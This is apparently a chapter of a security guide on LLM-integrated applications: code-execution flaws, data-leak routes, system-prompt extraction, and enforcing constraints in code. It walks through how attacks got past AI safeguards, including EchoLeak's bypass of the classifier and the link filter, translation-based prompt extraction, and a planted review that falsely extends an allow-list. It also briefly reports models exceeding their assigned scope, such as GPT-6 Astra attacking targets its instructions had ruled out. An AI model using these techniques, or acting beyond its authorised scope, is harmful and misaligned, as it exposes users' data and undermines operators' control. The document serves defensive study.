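*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023) provided the first systematic counts of these vulnerabilities and introduced a tool, LLMSmith. RCE stands for remote code execution, which means an outsider can run code on someone else's machine. The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, of which 19 were RCE and 13 received CVE numbers. They then attacked 51 applications and succeeded against 17, with code execution in 16 and SQL injection in one. They chose those 51 because they might be affected, so the one-third success rate is not an estimate for applications in general.

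A reviewer has to search a component for every interpreter it calls, because its purpose doesn't reliably indicate what it executes. For example, Vanna.AI is a library for asking databases questions in plain language, so a reviewer would probably examine its SQL. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* reports that prompt injection could also make the library run arbitrary code (CVE-2024-5565).

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied 529 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects. They attribute 24 of them (4.5%) to the use of unvalidated model output in sensitive operations. One is a 2023 flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, which ran model-written Python without a sandbox.

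The 4.5% figure is the share of reported flaws, not the share of applications that are vulnerable. The sample includes software for training and serving models, much of which never acts on a model's answer. It covers only popular open-source projects, so it excludes companies' private chatbots. Of the 529 reports, 348 came from a single bug-bounty site.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026) searched code instead of vulnerability reports. Unlike CodeQL and Semgrep, its scanner treats model output as the untrusted source and follows it to 236 dangerous functions. It then uses a language model to discard paths that an attacker can't influence or that an adequate check already protects. It found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities, compared with 17 for LLMSmith, though LLMSmith could not analyse some of the 35.

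The scanner reported 101 paths from model output to a dangerous function in 75 of 4,772 Python projects (1.6%). The researchers had picked the projects because each contained both a model call and a dangerous function. Half of the paths ended in `exec` or `eval`, Python's functions for running text as code. There is less evidence that attackers can exploit these paths. The team reported 40 paths to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five. Of the full scanner's 114 positive results, 36 were false alarms, partly because it overlooked checks that take effect only when the program runs.

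*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP tool servers, 27 of them command injection. In 43 of the 53, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation.

| Result | Reported flaws from unvalidated output (24) | Paths found by TaintP2X (101) | Flaws in tool servers (53) |
|---|---|---|---|
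| Code or command execution | 11 | 74 | 29 |
| File access | 4 | 15 | 9 |
| SQL injection | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Server-side request forgery | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Script in the browser | 3 | Not covered | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The columns count different things, so their totals aren't comparable, but code and command execution comes first in all three. SQL injection, the usual analogy for prompt injection, is much less common. The browser row probably understates the problem, since TaintP2X did not cover it and tool servers rarely render pages.

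Checks on model output can fail. He et al. describe a component for ComfyUI, a visual workflow program, that runs Python written by a model. Its developer blocked a list of dangerous functions, assuming the list was complete, but Python has other ways to write a file. In gpt-engineer, a tool that edits code, the program checked that each file path began with the permitted folder before it resolved the parts of the path that mean "go up one level", so a path could pass the check and still lead outside that folder. The program should resolve the path first. For generated code, a sandbox that limits what any code can access is safer than a list of blocked functions.

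Repairs can also be large and incomplete. Shi and colleagues found that a fix to a tool server changed 204 lines of code on average, and that 4 of 41 fixed flaws remained exploitable. They propose rewriting tool descriptions to warn the model about dangerous arguments, and having the model reconsider each call. Together, these measures cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 57% to 0.04% of attempts on their own benchmark. Without the reconsideration step, even a description that warned of the wrong vulnerability cut the rate to 10%, so some of the benefit seems to come from making the model generally more cautious. The researchers measured only attack success, so it is unclear how many legitimate calls the warnings block. The server's code also stays vulnerable to any caller that ignores the description.

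### Reviewing the support desk's database query

Suppose the first version of the furniture shop's assistant let the model write SQL and ran whatever it returned, using an account with full access to the database. The developer assumed customers would ask about their own orders and the model would write queries to match.

The reviewer first considers the worst possible query, which at this point could read or delete anything in the database. Making the account read-only prevents deletion. Limiting queries to the order table protects staff records. Neither change stops one customer from reading another's orders, because such a query is an ordinary read of a permitted table. If the shop had to keep free-form SQL, the database itself would have to hide every row that doesn't belong to the signed-in customer.

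A support desk asks the same few questions all day, so the shop can do without free-form SQL. The developer writes the query once:

```sql
SELECT order_no, order_date, price, status_code, tracking_no
FROM orders
WHERE account_id = :session_account
  AND order_no = :order_no
```

The model now supplies only an order number, through a tool call. The program rejects anything that isn't a whole number of the right length and passes valid order numbers to the database as values. The account number comes from the login session, and the tool has no argument that lets the model set it.

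The line with the account number is the one to check most carefully. Without it, the query would still be fully parameterised, so no text could change its structure, but it would have the same flaw as the public chatbot that gave away shipping details. Letting the model supply the account number would be just as bad.

The reviewer can test all this without the model by calling the tool's code directly while signed in as a test customer. Another customer's order number should return nothing, and a malformed value should produce an error. These results will still hold if the shop changes models, unlike results from the chat window, which depend on what the current model outputs during the test.

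The fix makes the application less flexible. A customer who asks for "the sofa I bought in March" has no order number to give, so the shop needs a second fixed query that lists the customer's own orders by date. Developers have to do more work to support each new kind of question.

The text on an uploaded receipt can still influence which of the customer's orders the model looks up, and the model can misreport a correct result. The program's database account can still read every order, so a bug in the login code would expose them all unless the shop also restricts that account's access. If someone later adds delivery instructions to the list of columns, the database becomes a fifth source on the map.

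The largest remaining risk comes from the query working as intended, because it puts a real customer's order into the context window.

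## Finding the routes by which output leaks data

A customer of the furniture shop is entitled to see the order that the program put into the context window, but whoever runs an image server named in the reply is not. The map already records who can receive data through each output. To find leaks, a reviewer adds to the map the protected information that each model call can read.

### What escapes, and how

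The kind of information leaked determines how bad the leak is and whether anyone can undo it. A developer can revoke a leaked credential, such as an API key (a password that one program uses to call another), within minutes, but can't make another user's record or a private document secret again. The developer can rewrite a leaked system prompt, but a competitor who copied the original will still have it.

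Each kind can leave by several routes:

| Route | Who can receive the data | Typical leak |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reply | The person using the application | The model repeats something that person has no right to see |
| Rendered image or link | Whoever runs the server in the address | The address itself contains the data |
| Tool argument | The service behind the tool, and the people it passes data to | An email includes details nobody asked for |
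| Public comment | Anyone | An assistant copies private code into a public project |
| Memory | Any later session that loads the note | The program loads one customer's note for another |
| Log | Staff, and outside companies that monitor the application | The program records whole conversations |

Reviewers tend to check only the visible reply. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for applications in which several agents share a task, reports leak rates of 27.2% for final outputs and 68.8% for messages between agents. It concludes that auditing only final outputs would miss 41.7% of violations. That figure almost equals the gap between the two rates, so it may be a share of test cases rather than of violations. In addition, a message between agents counts as output leakage only if the receiving agent, or someone who can read its messages, has no right to the data. Still, the result is a good reason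 to examine every row of the table.

### EchoLeak, control by control

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from an employee's Copilot session by sending one email. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question later. If Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal documents, instructions in the email could make the model put sensitive details from those documents into a web address in its reply.

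Microsoft had several controls in place. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct from public material how the attack got past each one.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect and block injected instructions. The control depended on injections looking like commands to an AI system. Aim Labs phrased the email as an ordinary business request to its human reader, and the classifier did not block it. The email also included a request not to mention it in the answer, so the employee saw no sign that outside text had influenced the answer.

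**Link redaction.** Copilot removed external links from a reply before displaying it. The filter recognised links in which the address directly follows the link text. The replies were written in Markdown, which also lets a writer put the address elsewhere in the text and refer to it, and the filter missed links in that form. Its developers had assumed that the filter and the program that displays the reply recognised the same links. It is safer to filter the output of the parser that the display uses.

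At this point the employee would still have had to click. An image removes that step, because the browser fetches it as soon as the reply appears.

A **content security policy** is a list, sent with a web page, of the servers from which the browser may load content. Copilot's policy blocked images from the attacker's server, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it. The browser requested the image through Teams, which forwarded the request to the attacker with the stolen data in the address. The policy could not stop an approved server from forwarding a request.

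Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairs in the spring and deployed a fix on its own servers in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) gives the same dates for the report and the fix. The flaw became public on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious exploitation and no need for customers to act. Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

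EchoLeak was new in that it leaked data without the user clicking anything. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which the data leaves when the user follows a link. Slack's AI assistant had such a flaw in 2024. A message planted in a public channel could make the assistant offer a link that carried data from the victim's private channels.

Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's changes included removing embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content, and reportedly adding options to keep external messages out of some answers. They also map eight defences against the steps of the attack, though they ran no experiments. In their mapping, strict limits on network requests stop the automatic leak, while labelling outside text and scanning output for sensitive data do not. One entry looks wrong. They mark a default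 of using only internal sources as a failure, yet they argue elsewhere that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The argument is more convincing, since the model can't follow instructions in an email that stays out of its context.

Every server on the recommended list of permitted addresses must refuse to forward requests, because EchoLeak bypassed a list of this kind. A content security policy also restricts only the browser, so it would not have stopped ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent in which OpenAI's servers sent the data.

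### System prompts leak from most applications

EchoLeak required a chain of bypasses to get data to an outsider, but a user trying to extract the system prompt needs only the visible reply. Two studies from 2026 measured how often such attempts succeed.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms. They sent each application a set of known extraction queries, ten times per query. Where possible, they asked the developer whether the output was the system prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of ten replies had consistent content and two researchers agreed. By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, with rates from 81.0% to 93.5% depending on the platform. A model can invent a plausible system prompt,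 and consistent replies make that less likely but don't rule it out.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt, so such instructions aren't enough to prevent leaks. It is harder to tell whether they help at all, because Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak also had them.

Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked. Some contained more:

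- details of workflows and tool calls (5.1%)
- private documents or other knowledge-base content (4.7%)
- the developer's personal details (2.9%)
- access secrets such as API keys (1.6%, or about 17 applications).

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* tested models instead of applications. It gave 363 models the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code, and a model counted as leaking if any reply contained an exact copy. The agent got the code from 296 models, or 86% of the 346 it could properly test. It could not properly test the other 17, for reasons such as audio-only output. The system prompt explicitly forbade revealing the code through translation, but 116 models included it when the agent asked them to translate their instructions.

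The remaining 50 models include some of the newest, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the last phase of the campaign, about 2,700 conversations produced only one more leak, which is decent evidence that some developers have made their models much harder to persuade. But other recent models, including Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5, leaked the code, and a model that resisted one agent may not resist another.

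The two similar rates measure different things. Yang and colleagues looked for leaks that recur with the same query. The other study counted a model as failing if it failed once, however many attempts the agent made, so its rate is not the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

### The cost of protecting the prompt

Yang and colleagues also tested seven existing defences and one of their own, AREA, on three small open models. They used 50 realistic system prompts, 200 attacks per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model scored how much of the prompt each defence let out and how good the answers to ordinary questions remained. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were:

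| Defence | How it works | Leakage, 1–10 (lower is better) | Answer quality, 1–10 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of added text | Add protective wording to the system prompt | 5.63–7.09 | 7.13–7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | Detects and suppresses leaks in the output | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt's words with learned vectors | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | Injects learned vectors inside the model instead of the prompt | 1.11 | 4.36 |
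| AREA | Keeps the prompt and adds learned vectors after a defensive instruction | 1.40 | 7.13 |

Adding text preserves answer quality but gives little protection. Replacing the readable prompt with vectors protects it well, but the vectors don't reproduce all of its instructions. With PromptKeeper, the other two models leaked much less, at 2.58 and 2.53, but their answer quality fell to 3.99 and 4.45. PromptKeeper relies on harmless replies being statistically similar, and replies to open-ended questions vary too much for that.

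AREA comes from an analysis of attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it generates the next one. In successful attacks, from the first word of its reply, the model gave little weight to the defensive instruction and much more to the attacker's query. Yang and colleagues train AREA's vectors to shift weight back to the instruction.

The resulting compromise is the best in the table, though the method's inventors also built the benchmark. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a model through an API lacks. Its protection also weakened when the researchers used the real prompt to pick the best attack queries. After 90 rounds, replies closely resembled the prompt in meaning, mostly through paraphrase. A real attacker can't choose queries that way, so this is a pessimistic test.

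### Whether a system prompt should hold a secret

A credential should never be in a system prompt, because the model doesn't need it. The program that runs the tool can attach the key after the model has written the call. One popular travel application in the study by Yang and colleagues had its map service key in the prompt. Its developer assumed that the model needed the key to plan a route, or that users would never see it. Moving the key into the tool's code would have taken almost no work. A developer who finds a key in a prompt should also replace it, since someone may already have copied it.

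Instructions are harder to move out of the prompt, because the model can't follow instructions it isn't given. A company that has spent months on their wording can reasonably keep them in the prompt and make them harder to extract, as long as it would lose only a commercial advantage if they leaked. If the furniture shop tells its assistant the lowest price it may accept, a customer who extracts the prompt will ask for that price. The shop can instead put the limit in a pricing tool that accepts or rejects offers. Customers may still find the limit by making many offers, so the tool should restrict how many they can make.

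This advice applies even to the newest models, despite their strong results. A developer may later switch to a cheaper model, and nothing in the code will record that the secret's safety depended on the old one.

### Data over-exposure

Leaks also occur when everyone involved is honest. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to take the date and amount of a payment from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. The agent reads the whole record and also sends the card number and security code. The user assumed that naming two fields would limit the email to those two.

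They call this "data over-exposure" and define it as the set of data from the original source that the agent sends to an outside recipient, excluding what the user asked it to send and what the receiving tool strictly needs to do the job. In the example, the over-exposed data is the card number and the security code.

AgentRaft finds such cases in three steps. First, it works out which tools can pass data to which others, to find chains from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data out. It then writes requests that name only certain fields and should make the agent follow each chain. Finally, it records what the agent sends and has three language models vote on whether each extra field was necessary.

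Lin and colleagues built four agents from real tools, covering office work, software development, social media and data analysis. All four ran on GPT-5.1 and used invented personal data.

| Unit | Over-exposed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool chains | 347 | 608 | 57.07% |
| Requests | 1,158 | 3,035 | 38.15% |
| Fields sent, in the affected requests only | 1,803 | 2,756 | 65.42% |

The share of requests is the most useful figure for a reviewer. The share of chains would probably rise with more requests per chain, because a chain counts if any one of its five test requests goes wrong. The paper presents the last figure as the share of all transmitted fields, but the total excludes fields from requests in which nothing went wrong, so the true share must be lower.

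The voting method agreed well with people who checked a sample. They judged about 97% of the fields it flagged to be over-exposed, and it flagged about 98% of the fields they judged over-exposed. But the sample came only from requests the method had flagged, so the check doesn't measure how often it wrongly passed a request. People can also disagree about what a task needs. Lin and colleagues could not inspect the internals of commercial agents, so the rates come only from their own four agents.

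The cause Lin and colleagues identify probably applies much more widely. Developers write tools that return whole records, because one such tool serves many tasks, and rely on the model to select the right parts. They suggest using tools that each return only what one task needs, or a program between the agent and the outside world that removes unnecessary fields. Narrow tools are safer where tasks are predictable, because the extra data never enters the context window. The filtering program still has to determine what each request needs, which the model failed to do correctly.

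### Why searching for the secret misses leaks

A program can search every output for known secrets or for marker strings, which are unique pieces of text planted in protected data. A match is strong evidence of a leak, but finding no match is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

Suppose a private note in the shop's files ends with a marker and says that a customer is moving to Leeds after a divorce. The model could translate the note, summarise it, spell it backwards or spread it over five replies. It could also repeat the note word for word but leave out the marker. In each case, searching the output for the marker finds nothing. Decoding the output before the search catches common encodings, but an attacker can invent a new encoding in the same message that asks for the data.

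Exact matching also makes studies undercount leaks. The researchers who extracted the 16-character code did not count partial, encoded or paraphrased leaks, including a partial leak by one model, so 296 is a minimum. Comparing meaning instead of wording catches some paraphrases but raises false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that two models' refusals scored as somewhat similar to the system prompt because the models explained why they were refusing.

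Searching the output for sensitive text misses some leaks. For example, if the assistant answers differently when a named person is a customer, the difference reveals that the person is a customer.

### Putting a ceiling on total leakage

An attacker can also collect a secret in small pieces. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that spread the extraction over several related queries, each of which may look harmless. The paper's detector, AdvGuard, therefore examines each query both alone and in relation to the user's other queries. In tests against two attacks that adapt to the model's replies, exact copies of the prompt leaked in at most 1% of cases. AdvGuard can still miss attacks whose pattern it doesn't recognise.

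A limit on the output itself works without recognising anything. If a reply can only be one of M different messages, someone who sees it learns at most log₂ M bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. After n replies, they have seen one of at most Mⁿ possible sequences, so they have learned at most:

n × log₂ M bits

A random code of 16 case-sensitive letters and digits contains about 95 bits (16 × log₂ 62). Suppose an assistant with such a code in its context can return only eight fixed status messages, and the program ends access after ten replies. Each reply conveys at most 3 bits, so ten convey at most 30. Even if the attacker fully controls the model's replies, about 65 bits remain unknown, which is far too many to guess. Without the limit on replies, 32 replies could convey the whole code.

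When the output is free text, the ceiling is too high to be useful. The code-extraction study allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply that long could carry about 34,000 bits, more than 350 times what is needed to leak the code.

The calculation holds only if M counts everything the recipient can observe, including refusals, error messages and differences in delay. The limit on replies must also apply to the secret, not to each account, because otherwise an attacker with a hundred accounts would get a hundred times as many replies. The ceiling protects random keys much better than ordinary facts. A four-digit PIN contains about 13 bits, so five status messages could reveal it, and revealing whether someone is a customer takes only one bit.

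### Checks for each route

Keeping a secret out of the context window protects it on every route, so the reviewer should start there. For information the model needs, each route requires its own check in ordinary code. The reviewer can test most of these checks by feeding the code a hand-written output, without running the model.

| Route | Check | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reply | Load only what this user may read | Print the full context for a test user and look for anything else |
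| Rendered image or link | Parse the reply, strip scripts and outside images, and allow links only to fixed addresses that don't forward requests | Display a reply that contains every form of link the parser accepts |
| Tool argument | Let the program set the recipient, and accept only the fields the task needs | Call the tool with a different recipient and an extra field |
| Public comment | Block posting once a session has read private data, or have a person approve the exact text | Open a private file in a test session, then try to post |
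| Memory | Let the program choose the account, and keep credentials and copied records out of notes | Sign in as a second customer and list the notes that load |
| Log | Remove sensitive fields before storage and limit who can read the rest | Process an order with a unique address and search the log for it |

A list of allowed fields can't control what the model writes in a free-text field, such as the body of an email, so the recipient check matters more there. The log test finds only exact copies, which is enough for fields the program writes itself but not for the model's replies.

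The furniture shop can reduce the data that could leak by retrieving less of it. Its order query returns the date, price, status and tracking number for every question, but a customer who asks where a parcel is needs only the status and tracking number. A separate query for deliveries would keep the date and price out of the context window. If the customer then asks what the sofa cost, the program has to run another query, which makes the answer slightly slower.

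## Checking whether constraints are enforced or only stated

The furniture shop can put the rule "email only the signed-in customer" in the system prompt, or it can write a mail tool that takes the address from the customer's account. The shop's documentation might describe the rule identically in both cases, but the model can break it only in the first, because the mail tool doesn't let the model supply an address.

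A reviewer can test whether a constraint is enforced by writing a forbidden call by hand and submitting it to the program, as in the tests of the database query and the leak routes. If the program executes the call, the constraint was only stated, like the £50 refund limit.

Constraints differ in who enforces them, and that determines what the check can take into account:

| Constraint | Enforced by | Information available | When it runs | How it usually fails |
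|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in a prompt | The model | The whole context window, including any attacker's text | While the model writes | The model follows other text or makes a mistake |
| Output schema | A parser | The form of one output | Before the program uses the output | The value has the right form but is the wrong value |
| Allow-list in code | The program | One value and a list | Before the call | The list is too broad, or one mode of the program skips it |
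| Rule on one tool call | The program | The call's arguments and the current database | Before the call | The rule is wrong, or the danger comes from an earlier call |
| Rule over a sequence of calls | The program | The pending call and a record of earlier ones | Before each call | The record is incomplete, or the rule is wrong |
| Human approval | A person | Whatever the screen shows | Before the call, if the program stops to ask | The person doesn't read the request, or nobody is there |

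### An allow-list written into the prompt

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* tests a prompt rule with TicketOracle, a purpose-built application that answers questions about concerts. Its assistant has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The tool runs on the same server as an administration service that can list and delete users. The service accepts connections only from that server, on the assumption that no outsider can send requests from there. But an outsider who can steer the model can use the tool to send them.

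The study covers five attack scenarios. In four of them, the attacker types into the chat and tries to make the assistant:

- find out whether a service is listening on an internal port
- reveal user records
- change the application's data, for example by deleting a user
- make a similar change through an address that returns an empty response (a "blind" request).

In the fifth, the attacker plants a concert review containing an instruction, and the assistant reads it when another user asks about the concert.

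The researchers ran each attack ten times against seven models in April 2026. They also tested a version whose system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The table shows successes out of ten.

| Model | Port | Records | Change | Blind change | Planted review, no list | Planted review, list in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
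| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the list, 143 of the 280 direct attacks succeeded, but with it, every model refused them all. Only the model read the list, and no code compared an address with it, so the paper's explanation that the list catches forbidden addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them can't be right.

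The planted review exploited this with a claim that the list had been extended, and Llama accepted the claim every time. The prompt's author had assumed that only the developer could change the list, but the list and the review were both text in the same context window.

The researchers added the false claim to the attack only when they tested the version with the list, so Llama's rise from six to ten doesn't show that the list made it more vulnerable. They also ran all ten trials in one conversation, where each reply could influence the next.

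The scores may also miss some harm. Except for blind changes, a trial counted as a success only if the model made the request and repeated the result to the user. If a model deleted a user and didn't mention it, the attack counted as a failure.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack, but the researchers did not try to optimise their attacks against particular models. Models also exceed their authorised scope without an attacker. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after internal tests in which it tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. Stating the scope explicitly may not prevent this. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets that its instructions had put out of scope, according to Eastern Eye's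 *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

The program would enforce TicketOracle's list if it built each address itself, as the furniture shop's program does. The administration service should also require a login, so that a request from the right machine isn't enough.

### A valid call to the wrong person

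A schema describes the permitted form of an output, such as which fields it must contain and the type of each value. A program can use the schema to reject malformed output before acting on it, but a tool call that satisfies the schema can still do the wrong thing.

Suppose the shop gives its employees their own version of the assistant. An employee can open any customer's record and email any customer, so the mail tool can no longer take the recipient from the login. An employee asks the assistant to send customer C-1041 their delivery details, and the model writes:

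```json
{
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "C-2210",
    "subject": "Your delivery",
    "body": "Your sofa will arrive on Tuesday at 14 Mill Lane."
  }
}
```

The schema requires a recipient made up of "C-" and four digits, plus a text subject and body. This call passes, even though it gives C-1041's address to a stranger. A stricter pattern wouldn't prevent this, because the two customer numbers have the same form, and neither would looking up the number in the customer database, because C-2210 is a real customer.

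The program could write a new schema for each request, with C-1041 as the only permitted recipient in this case. The parser would then reject a call with any other recipient. But this works only if the program already knows the right recipient, in which case it can fill in the field itself.

Schemas work better when the format they require limits the possible damage, as with the fixed-length order numbers and the eight status messages in the earlier examples.

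### Allow-lists that the program skips

The shop could allow email only to registered customers. This would stop the staff assistant from writing to outsiders, but the assistant could still write to C-2210, who is a registered customer.

A program can also ignore a list of permitted commands. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, let operators list the commands it could run, but earlier versions ignored the detailed list in one mode, according to the advisory text published by Miggo. An operator who had written the list could reasonably have thought the program enforced it. A reviewer should therefore try a forbidden command in every mode the company uses, especially the unattended ones.

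### Rules on a single call

Checking some rules requires the current state of a database. For example, whether an airline may cancel a booking can depend on the fare, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the journey. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies such rules in the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to handle customers' requests.

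The benchmark's tools check that a call is well formed but leave the model to enforce much of the airline's policy, which it is given as a document. If the model cancels a booking that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the tool carries out the cancellation and returns no error. The study calls this a silent policy violation. Other examples include changing the number of passengers, which the policy never allows, and acting on a customer's claim without verifying it.

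When GPT-4o mini acted as the agent, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool error. This figure would include other mistakes that raise no error, such as a permitted change to the wrong booking, so it does not measure the share of failures caused by policy violations.

Reddy and colleagues added four deterministic gates. Before a tool changes anything, each gate compares the proposed call with the database and either allows it or rejects it with a reason. The gates contain no language model. To audit them, the researchers checked whether the benchmark's reference solution also avoided each blocked change:

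| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

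The gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The estimated chance that the agent would succeed at a task five times in a row rose more, from 8% to 26%.

Blocking calls helps an agent finish its work in this benchmark because a forbidden change usually ruins the task, while a rejection gives the agent a reason and a chance to do something else. The success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on tasks where a gate rejected a call. On the other tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

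In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with gates and at most once in 16 without them. The customer's story could persuade the model, but the gate checked the booking record.

The evidence is weaker for more capable models. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat the test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. They also tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they had written them for. They did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much.

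A deterministic gate gives the same answer every time, even when its rule is wrong. Of the baggage gate's 42 rejections, 40 blocked changes that the task required, and such a gate could do real harm in a live service. The paper credits the cancellation gate with almost all the improvement, but removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by only 2 points, so I doubt it deserves that much of the credit.

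A company that controls its tools should enforce its rules inside them. The benchmark's retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, and adding extra gates did not help. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, but part of it came from a gate that blocked valid retries.

If a gate crashes, the researchers' program lets the call through, which avoids blocking legitimate work during an experiment. A company that copies these gates to protect refunds or private records should make them block the call instead.

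### A rule over a sequence of calls

The cancellation gate needs only the current call and the database. To prevent the staff assistant's misdirected email, the program must also track which records are already in the context window. The shop therefore needs a rule that after the assistant reads a customer's record, it may send email only to that customer.

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order of events. For all customers *c* and *r*, the rule is:

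□((mail(*r*) ∧ ◇⁻read(*c*)) ⇒ *r* = *c*)

The square means "at every point in the run", and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier point". So whenever the assistant emails *r* after reading the record of *c*, *r* and *c* must be the same customer.

Here is a short run in which every call passes the single-call checks:

| Step | Call | Single-call checks | Sequence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the record of C-1041 | Pass: employees may read customer records | Allow, and remember C-1041 |
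| 2 | Look up C-1041's parcel | Pass: the order exists | Allow |
| 3 | Email C-1041 | Pass: valid form, registered customer | Allow: the customers match |
| 4 | Email C-2210 | Pass: valid form, registered customer | Block: C-1041 and C-2210 differ |

The rule needs very little code. The program keeps a set of the customers whose records it has read and runs this check before each email:

```python
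def may_send(recipient, customers_read):
    return all(c == recipient for c in customers_read)
```

If the employee opens a second customer's record in the same session, the assistant can't email either customer. This is inconvenient but correct, because the context window now contains both records. The program can start each customer's case with a fresh context window and an empty set. If it empties the set but keeps the old context, the check will pass even though the first record is still in the context window. CaMeL, a design that tracks where individual values came from, could allow more emails without a fresh context window.

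It is easy to write a weaker rule by mistake. If the shop required the assistant to read a customer's record before emailing that customer, the assistant could read both records and email C-1041's address to C-2210 without breaking the rule.

The mail rule covers only mail. If the assistant can also save a note about C-1041 and load it while handling C-2210's case, the program must add C-1041 to the new session's set when it loads the note.

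### How VIGIL enforces sequence rules

Hand-written code is enough for one rule, but an agent may have to follow hundreds. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A skill's documentation often contains rules that nothing enforces, such as validating a file before using it.

VIGIL works in four steps:

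1. A recorder outside the agent turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, an outcome and part of the output.
2. A language model translates the written rules into a formal language, using only actions and values that occur in the run.
3. Before a pending call executes, a solver checks whether that call and the events so far contradict any rule.
4. If they do, the program running the agent blocks the call, and VIGIL identifies the event that broke the rule.

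The monitor can check immediately whether a call is forbidden or lacks a required earlier step. If a rule requires something to happen later, the monitor has to wait until the run ends to check it.

VIGIL's language can express the shop's mail rule as one statement for each customer number in the run. Its "until" form suits the version with fresh context windows: after the assistant reads C-1041's record, it may not email anyone but that customer until the program clears the context.

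Li and colleagues tested the monitor on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with two systems that check each pending call and with a language model that read the whole run:

| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent (permissions for each tool call) | 40 | 47 |
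| AgentSpec (rules triggered by a pending action) | 34 | 12 |

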